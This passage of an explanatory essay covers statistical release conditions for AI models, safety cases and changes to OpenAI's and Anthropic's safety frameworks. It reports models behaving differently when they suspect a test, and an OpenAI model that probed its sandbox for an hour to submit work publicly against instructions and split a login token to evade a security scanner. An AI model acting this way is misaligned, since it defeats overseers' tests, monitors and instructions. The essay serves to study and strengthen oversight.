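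The 95% level is only a convention. Kaur instead derives a standard from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, the regulator needs 915 clean trials before release is the better choice. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs 9,204. A company that finds those numbers excessive has to argue that an unsafe release is less bad than the regulator assumes, or that the model was probably safe to begin with, and outsiders can examine either claim.

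All these figures assume independent trials, which real test sets rarely provide. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones, and a clean result rules out a failure rate of roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. (Kaur treats this shortcut as a first approximation and recommends a model of the clustering itself for the final bound.)

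What the developer counts also matters. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave a response worse than a refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, but the report did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The share of bad responses is what matters for users, and it can't be calculated from the published numbers. Counting errors can be much larger with human attackers. If an expert tries a hundred attacks, each adapted to the last reply, they count as one trial, because a different expert might have tried entirely different attacks.

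A small test can still provide strong evidence if the attackers are good. Suppose a red-team exercise breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model survives the exercise, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. But the developer has to measure those percentages by having its attackers test a model it knows is unsafe, and Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports the result.

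### Good models that fail

So far the aim has been to avoid a false pass, in which a model that truly misses the floor clears the test. The opposite mistake is a false block, in which a model that meets the floor fails the test. Tests that allow no failures often produce false blocks. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, still has at least one failure in 299 trials about 26% of the time. If the release condition has ten independent tests of this kind, such a model passes all ten only about 5% of the time, which would give its developer good reason to object to the condition.

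The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing each test in the table below.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a model at 0.1% fails one test | Chance that it passes ten such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 8% | 42% |
| 1,049 | 5 | Under 0.1% | 99% |

The longest test costs three and a half times as much as the shortest. It still costs much less than delaying a good model, at least when a computer can run and grade the trials, but it may be too expensive when each trial takes a human expert a day.

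The choice of statistical method can also cause false blocks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the failure rate. The paper acknowledges that this method is very cautious and could force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. When failures are rare, it requires far more trials than the exact method. With no failures, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 trials to put the rate below 1%, while the exact method needs 299. A release condition that requires a confidence bound should specify how to calculate it.

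### Many tests, one decision

A rule that requires a model to pass every test doesn't need a multiple-testing correction, the stricter standard that statisticians usually set for each test when they run several. The correction matters when one success is enough. A drug that does nothing, but gets ten independent chances to look effective at the 5% level, will succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

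*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger 1980, the report version of a 1982 journal article) proves this for products that must meet several standards at once. Its example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards, including those for tear strength, colourfastness and flammability. Under the procedure, known as the intersection-union test, the buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

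Suppose Larkfield's model truly misses the floor for unauthorised actions. Larkfield can release it only if it passes that test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other tests can only block release, so the chance of a false pass stays at or below 5% regardless of how many tests there are or how their results are correlated. The chance is highest when the model only just misses one floor and easily clears the others. If it just misses two floors and the tests are independent, the chance falls to 0.25%. False passes are therefore often rarer than the nominal rate, and *Familial inference* (2022) describes such tests as generally conservative.

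Drug regulators use the same logic. When a medicine must show an effect on each of two main outcomes, the US FDA calls them co-primary endpoints. The trial needs no correction for testing two outcomes because success on only one isn't enough, but it is more likely to miss a real benefit, according to *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a summary of the agency's guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

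Requiring a model to pass every test makes a developer more likely to block a good model. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which concerns experiments on commercial products, shows that all-must-pass tests need an adjustment for these false blocks, though not for false passes. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To have at least an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 98% chance on each, which the developer achieves by making every test longer.

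Statisticians have also suggested a less demanding fix. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may loosen the standard for each test to make up for the low chance of passing them all. If two independent tests each give a model just below the floor about a 22% chance of passing, a model that just misses both floors would pass both tests only 5% of the time. The case to worry about for a release condition is a model that just misses one floor and easily clears the other, which would pass both tests about 22% of the time.

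### Trying again

The protection against false passes disappears if the developer can repeat a failed test until the model passes. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test that allows no failures. If each attempt uses fresh items, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 14% with three attempts and about 40% with ten. The model must still meet every requirement, but one passing attempt is enough to meet each of them, so the same arithmetic applies as in the useless drug example.

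Developers have legitimate reasons to test again, since a failure is supposed to lead to retraining. If retraining lowered the true rate to 0.1%, the next pass is probably deserved. But engineers tend to credit a pass to whatever they changed, and a pass looks the same even if the change did nothing. The developer may also make extra attempts without recognizing them as attempts, such as testing six versions of the model and submitting the best, or adjusting the grader after seeing which answers it marked as failures.

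Forbidding all retests would reject too many good models. The model at 0.1% that fails the 299-trial test 26% of the time would fail two in a row only about 7% of the time, so most good models that fail once would pass a second attempt. If the developer announces beforehand that it may try three times, and lengthens each test from 299 clean trials to 408, the chance of a false pass across all three attempts stays below 5%. For ten attempts, each test needs 528. Rules limiting retests belong in the condition itself, because nobody at the company will want to propose them after a failure.

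### Failures that more trials will not reveal

A confidence bound covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of trials, and it assumes that those trials resemble real use. Kaur points out that, in the extreme case, a model could behave perfectly on every kind of request in the test and harmfully on nearly every other kind, so a clean result would put no limit on the harm. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't settle how well the sets represent real attackers, who also write unusual prompts, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

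A developer can also train on the test, deliberately or by accident. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and into the training data. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Contamination in that test would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution, but a leaked refusal test would make a model look safer than it is. Keeping the questions private helps, but it may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on documents describing how safety tests work raised its safety scores, although the model never mentioned that it might be under test.

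*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models distinguish records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance, and that models which remark on being tested also tend to refuse more. This correlation doesn't show that awareness causes refusal, since an obviously dangerous request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. Experiments that change the awareness itself are more informative. In work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such reasoning reduced it.

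Awareness of being tested affects some models more than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one group of researchers found stated awareness had little effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks, while another found that it raised refusals in one such model, Kimi K2.5. Companies usually measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), but this misses any awareness the model doesn't express. Researchers can also steer a model's internal activity towards that of ordinary use. In one experiment, they trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code only during tests, and this steering reduced the habit. It is unclear how well steering would work on a frontier model that nobody had trained to behave differently during tests.

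If a model becomes cautious whenever it suspects a test, extra trials hardly help. Three thousand prompts would give a tight bound on its failure rate when cautious, but that bound doesn't apply to its behaviour with customers.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A test can also miss a failure because it ends too early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught.

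In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest rules told entrants to submit through GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and submitted publicly. In another case a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two pieces so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, then joined them when the program ran. It wrote openly in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

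OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

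The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it used failures that OpenAI already knew about and had just worked to prevent, and because the company gave no counts from which to calculate a bound. OpenAI does report that improving on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is some sign that the model learned more than the test items. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers also need limited release, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model. That conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to release models in stages, but the episode supports it, because running the old tests ten times as often would probably not have exposed a model that needed an hour to find its way out.

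Larkfield's permissions test could easily have the same flaw. Suppose its agent has a 0.2% chance of exceeding its permissions in each hour of work, and every test task lasts an hour. With enough trials, the agent would clear the 1% limit, but a customer who leaves it running for a day would face a risk of about 4.7%.

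## Writing the conditions into a safety case

Larkfield tested its agent on hour-long tasks, but some customers will leave it running for a day. To conclude anything about day-long use, the company needs an argument that connects the test to that use. A safety case puts that argument in writing so that other people can challenge it. Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces them to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

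### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of tasks". Evidence is a test report, log or other record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Results from 500 test tasks support a claim about customers' tasks only if the two sets of tasks are alike, and the developer must explain why they are in the argument. Large claims are supported by smaller ones, and the smallest are supported directly by evidence.

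A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting challenges from undercutting ones. A rebutting challenge is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the agent deleting a customer's files without permission. An undercutting challenge is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim. Larkfield's claim faces an undercutting challenge from the customer who runs the agent for a day. The claim may still be true of that customer, but an hour-long test gives Larkfield no grounds for saying so.

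Claims about AI systems also need explicit limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text drawn from internal data. It also describes claims that hold only while the system stays within the range its developer has tested. Such a system must detect when it leaves that range and either stop or hand over to a person. Larkfield could limit its claim to one-hour sessions and make the agent stop at the end of each.

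A release condition enters the safety case as a claim, such as "this model meets the release condition that the board adopted on 12 January". To match a rule that every condition must pass, the case's top claim has to depend on this claim and all the others holding, so that one failed condition defeats it. If the claim is instead one of several independent reasons for believing the model safe, the others can outweigh a failure.

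By default, a safety case doesn't block release when a system misses a floor, so a developer that wants this rule has to write it down separately. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure, accepts "adequate mitigation" when a system fails to meet a requirement. It also allows a case to conclude that a system isn't safe enough, but leaves the decision to use the system to the person responsible for operating it.

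### Larkfield's case, before and after the failure

Larkfield's top claim is that version 1 of its model, with version 1 of its safeguards, is acceptably safe for general release as an agent, in sessions of up to an hour, for the next six months. This claim depends on five smaller claims, all of which must hold. The percentages in the evidence column are 95% upper confidence bounds, calculated as in the previous section.

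| Claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gives usable weapons help on at most 1% of requests | 1 failure in 500 (bound 0.95%) | The test requests resemble real attackers' requests |
| 2. It completes at most 5% of attacks for a hostile user | 10 failures in 500 (bound about 3.4%) | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |
| 3. It exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of tasks | 8 failures in 500 (bound about 2.9%) | The test tasks resemble customers' tasks |
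| 4. An outside team with six weeks cannot copy the weights | One team tried and failed | Larkfield's own AI agents, which work on its servers, stay within their permissions |
| 5. No other route leads to severe harm | Outside experts searched for other routes | The experts knew enough to find them |

In January the evidence column was empty, and the case was a plan for what Larkfield would have to show. In June the third claim fails because Larkfield can't show that it is true. The top claim depends on all five, so it fails too.

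Claims 1 and 2 still hold, because their evidence doesn't depend on how the agent treats permissions. Claim 4 would still appear as a pass in a list of scores, since the outside team again failed to copy the weights, but it is now less secure. The argument for it depends on agents inside the company keeping to their permissions, and Larkfield's engineers already use the new model as such an agent. An agent that exceeds its permissions in 1.6% of tasks might open a server that the outside team couldn't reach. Before relying on claim 4 again, Larkfield has to block its agents' access to the weights or repeat the exercise with an agent on the inside.

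Retraining produces version 2 of the model, but the evidence for claims 1 and 2 came from version 1. Training an agent to respect permissions could also change which requests it refuses, so Larkfield has to rerun the tests for both claims or give a good reason why the old results still apply.

### A pattern for several thresholds

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a reusable outline for cases like this one. The top claim is that a system meets thresholds T₁ to Tₙ for deployment in a stated context. The developer supports it with three arguments. The first breaks "safe" down into measurable quantities, each tied to a threshold. The second combines the results under an aggregation rule, F, which the developer must declare in advance along with its treatment of uncertainty and correlation. The third justifies the thresholds and their order of priority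 by citing a policy or regulation. The supporting evidence includes test data, worst-case analyses, and records of how the developer selected the thresholds.

The paper leaves the form of F open. An average would satisfy the pattern if the developer declared it beforehand, and Larkfield's model would pass under that rule. A strict release condition requires F to be the all-must-pass rule, which compares the lower confidence bound on each success rate with its own threshold. Larkfield's lower bound for permissions is about 97.1%, below the 99% floor, so the model would fail regardless of its other results.

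The order of priority among thresholds is a possible loophole. The paper includes it because thresholds can conflict, as when training that improves one result worsens another. But a developer that is allowed to rank its thresholds can give the lowest rank to one it missed. Under a strict condition, the developer can use the ranking to decide which failure to repair first, but not to excuse any failure.

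Justifying a threshold means showing the calculation behind it, as Larkfield can for its 1% limit. One of the paper's own illustrations requires less. In it, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, with no confidence bound or explanation of what the score measures. The paper's case study, an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, doesn't test the threshold pattern because it uses a different one, based on comparison with human reviewers.

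### A trial with an invented robot maker

A well-organised safety case can still mislead if nobody in charge understands it, and AI tools now make it easy to produce one that merely looks coherent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried out a method for exposing gaps in understanding. Four people spent twelve weeks playing the experts who write a safety case and the executive who relies on it. Their invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company requires a very low risk of injury and less than $10 million in harm from faulty code.

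The team began with the published safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). RobotCorp could not rely on this case. It covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which customers don't receive with the model. Reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The case also had unresolved defeaters.

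The team concluded that it couldn't make a case for deploying the agent as first proposed, so it widened the definition of the system to include the whole software development process and the robots' surroundings, and added controls to catch harmful code. It also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to spend more on controls and evidence, leaving deployment for later.

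The finished case therefore did not argue that the agent was ready to use. The team had no evidence yet for the new controls and did not analyse the remaining risk. It designed tests of whether the executive understood the case, but nobody took them. Of the 18 defeaters listed, 17 were still unresolved. One was that nobody had derived the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000. Another was that the Google case had not precisely defined "basic situational awareness", which left room to design or interpret the tests to suit a desired conclusion.

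Barrett and colleagues' main finding is that searching for weaknesses changed the engineering and the decision as well as the document. For example, comparing the safety case with guidance on human insiders revealed routes to harm that were missing from the case, such as an AI manipulating employees or helping an outsider get into company systems. This is encouraging but modest evidence for the method, because the person who devised it helped with the trial and no second team wrote an ordinary safety case for comparison.

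When its argument failed, RobotCorp's team also redefined the system and the decision until a different argument worked. This was reasonable because the new decision permitted less than the old one. The same method would be dangerous if a team used it to approve deployment on the same evidence despite the failure.

### Rewriting the argument

Larkfield's chief executive could ask for that, and the safety team could do it in several ways. For example, it could reword claim 3 to count only violations that do serious damage. None of the eight did, so the model would then have no failures in 500 tasks, the bound would drop to 0.6%, and the model would pass. But the board chose the 1% limit to keep serious incidents to about one a year. At 10 million tasks a year, a 0.6% rate of seriously damaging violations would mean 60,000 serious incidents a year.

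Alternatively, the team could add a monitor, replay the eight failures and find that it stops seven. One failure in 500 gives an upper bound of 0.95%, below the 1% limit. The monitor could be a real improvement, but the engineers built it after studying those eight failures, so only fresh tasks would show whether it stops other failures. Or the team could drop the limit and argue that the new model exceeds its permissions less often than the old one. Larkfield's board could have chosen that standard in January but did not.

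Safety engineers use all these kinds of argument legitimately, which makes the rewriting hard to spot. Tim Kelly of the University of York named the result the "Apologetic Safety Case" and summed it up as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns the regulator's inspectors about similar common faults, including justifications "tagged on" after the decision and difficulties "argued away". Authors also use up a safety margin meant for one uncertainty to cover a weakness elsewhere.

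### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In the best-known failure of a safety case, the writers assumed from the start that the aircraft they were assessing was safe. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's original manufacturer had recently produced a safety case that declared the Nimrod safe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

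Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. The manufacturer handed the case over as complete, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

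The Nimrod case shows how much contrary information authors can leave in plain view when they already know what they will conclude. It isn't direct evidence of how safety cases survive a failed test, because nobody rewrote it to get around one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable", and the review found that a competent one would have prevented the loss. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the armed services or their regulator write them instead of industry. A frontier developer that writes its own case has the same interest in the conclusion as a manufacturer, although it knows its system better than the outside consultants Haddon-Cave criticised.

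Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the fault lies in the safety case method itself, and argued against relying on it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her central objection is that confirmation bias leads people who are asked to argue that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, she added that reviewers have the same bias, and that detailed rules based on past experience would work better. She also wrote in the 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation, so simply comparing accident rates can't isolate the effect of safety cases.

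Leveson argued in the discussion that following a required process leaves no room for confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose which evidence to present. Chambers (2014) replied that developers answer even prescribed questions in the way that makes them look best, and never answer questions that nobody thought to ask. Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft wouldn't be just as biased.

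Other defenders of safety cases concede more. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the complaint that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias. To counter it, Hawkins proposes that the people writing a case look for reasons each layer of claims could be wrong before adding the next, and that independent reviewers examine the case at several points. Hawkins illustrates the method on an insulin pump, which shows that people can follow it but not that it changes their conclusions.

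A pre-committed release condition combines the two approaches by putting a fixed rule inside an argument that the developer otherwise designs. Leveson's point is another reason to fix the test and the grading as well as the floor, because fixing each one leaves the developer less to choose after the results arrive. But her alternative of regulating entirely by rules drawn from experience suits aircraft better than frontier models, which have little history. Someone still has to argue that the fixed tests cover the right dangers, and that argument is still open to the bias she describes.

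### What a reviewer should check

The most useful document for a reviewer is the safety case as it stood before testing. The developer should deposit a dated copy with someone outside the company, because a company can edit its own files. The reviewer then compares that copy with the final version, line by line. The floors, test items and grading instructions should be fixed before the first test run, even if that run is a pilot. If Larkfield had set its floor after a pilot and before the official test, the dates would have looked right even though the board already knew roughly how the model would score.

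Any claim that changed after the results needs an explanation, however small the change. Adding "seriously damaging" to claim 3 is enough to turn a failure into a pass. The reviewer should ask for the result under both the old wording and the new. Barrett and colleagues suggest further questions, such as whether the safety case leaves out awkward facts, plays down disagreement among experts, or narrows the system's boundary to make the argument work.

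Reviewers should compare the list of defeaters in the same way. If a defeater was open in January and closed in June, they should look for new evidence, not just new wording. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns against making an unsupported assumption early in a case and treating it as fact later, and against postponing problems to an action plan with no firm dates. Disagreement among experts should also be recorded. Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, an official who rejects specialist advice must give a reasoned justification with evidence, and a more senior person must endorse it if the advisers keep raising the same concern.

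Some changes after a failed test are corrections, so the reviewer shouldn't reject every change. If Larkfield's engineers blame some of the eight failures on faulty tasks, the reviewer should ask whether they also checked the 492 tasks that the model passed. If they checked only the failures, correcting the faulty tasks they found could only improve the score.

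## Checking what a company has promised and how the promise has changed

Outsiders seldom see a developer's safety case before a release, but anyone can read its safety framework and compare it with earlier versions. Readers can judge how complete the framework's release condition is by checking what blocks a release, whether that rule includes a number, who decides whether a model has met it, and who may change it.

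The last two matter as much as the first two, because if Larkfield's chief executive could both judge the results and rewrite the floors, even the company's strict rule would hold only as long as the chief executive wanted.

Small differences in wording also matter. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of company frameworks and ranks their verbs by strength. The strongest are "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain descriptions of what the company does, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". If a company promises to test for several dangers, deleting cyberattacks from the list narrows the promise when the list was introduced with "including", but not when it was introduced with "for example".

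A version number doesn't guarantee that two readers have the same text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file without giving it a new version label. Most of the replacements made minor corrections, such as fixing typos. But in March 2025, Meta deleted wording so that its framework no longer covered models that match the most advanced ones, only models that exceed them. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its text therefore needs a dated copy.

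### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI may not deploy it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

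To decide whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

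The efficacy thresholds could serve as numeric minimums, but the framework gives no figures for them. It also doesn't require OpenAI to set them before testing, or to block a release that misses one. In its announcement of this version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts in practice as sufficiently minimizing a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the new text clearer than the old but objected that its sections on safeguards mostly omit how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

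The 2023 version was easier to check because it set a limit of "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI measured that risk by rerunning the ability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it calls "flawed" in the changelog of the 2025 version. The criticism is fair, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on such a test even though a skilled attacker could still get dangerous help from it. Testing each safeguard separately should be more accurate, but OpenAI dropped its stated limit when it changed the method, and it could have set a new one.

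### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without involving the group. It also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

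The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership again decides. The chief executive can therefore approve a release that the group advised against, or change the rule that blocked it. The main check is a board committee, which can review these decisions, and the board may reverse them. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled the group would have trouble hiding it from the staff.

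OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy regulators, adds some procedure for making changes. Any of several senior officers may propose a change, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI must present important changes to the board committee "for oversight" and publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of the update, so it can change the text up to a month before explaining why. This framework also covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

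The advisory group depends on the staff who prepare its evidence, and it has become less clear who they are. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

### Adjusting after a rival's release

OpenAI may lower the level of safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Four safeguards limit this clause:

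- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If an attacker can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding the same help, and it may lose customers to a less careful company. Publicly acknowledging the change is also more honest than quietly lowering a standard.

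But the clause can permit a large drop. Suppose Larkfield had a similar clause, and a rival released a model that withheld weapons help on only 80% of requests. Larkfield could lower its own floor from 99% to 81% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to conclude that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, which is easier to argue once the rival's model is available to everyone. Larkfield would make that judgement itself, when it already had a finished model ready to release.

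A rival's release can also influence OpenAI even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The clause's four safeguards don't apply to that judgement, so OpenAI could accept a higher risk because of a rival without announcing an adjustment.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

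In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 18 August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. The company said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, but gave no date. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the rewrite was already under way.

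On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, still under the April 2025 framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from training to deployment. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework itself by early December 2026.

The old text gives examples of safeguards for the High level but little guidance on a Critical model. At the Critical level, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would be good enough. This requirement is the closest thing in the framework to a strict block. When the new version appears, the first thing to check is whether OpenAI must still halt, and the second is whether the standard for safeguards includes a number.

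### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made its first promise to pause in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training larger models, delay releasing new ones, or both, whenever it could not implement the safeguards for the level its models had reached.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, weakened this. If a model needed the next level of safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve faster or simpler temporary measures, as long as those measures gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the account Anthropic published with the new version.

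Some firm promises remained. Version 2.2, from May 2025, committed Anthropic to pause training if a model in training was as capable as one that required stricter security and that security was not ready. In some circumstances it would delete the model's weights. (The same version also narrowed what the stricter security had to protect against, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4.)

Version 2.0 also contains an early example of a company loosening a rule after failing to meet it. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had allowed better tests and a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. It also admitted to three other shortfalls, including some tests that left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. The company deserves credit for publishing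 these shortfalls, and a three-day delay was hardly dangerous. Still, one of the two lessons it drew was that its policy needed more flexibility, which a company could conclude after almost any missed deadline.

By early 2026 the policy's thresholds had become hard to apply. One covered models that could automate AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a case addressing the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

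Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. The measures it thought the whole industry should take became recommendations.

A narrower promise replaced the old one. It applies only if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 also introduced public roadmaps of safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed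 models.

Under the new promise in version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay a release unless there is clear evidence that it leads its competitors, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does. Uncertainty about competitors therefore counts in favour of release, whereas under a strict release condition, uncertainty about a model's safety counts against it.

In the company's favour, a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it, and a modest promise the company keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it would abandon under pressure. Outsiders can also plan better if they know that Anthropic won't necessarily stop. But the promise lapses when rivals are close, which is when a developer is most tempted to release an unsafe model.

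Zhu counts the main change, the end of the unilateral pause, as properly announced because Anthropic explained it at length. But in its account of the revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic clearly identified only 28 of the 86 changes that Zhu considers important. It never mentioned, for example, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

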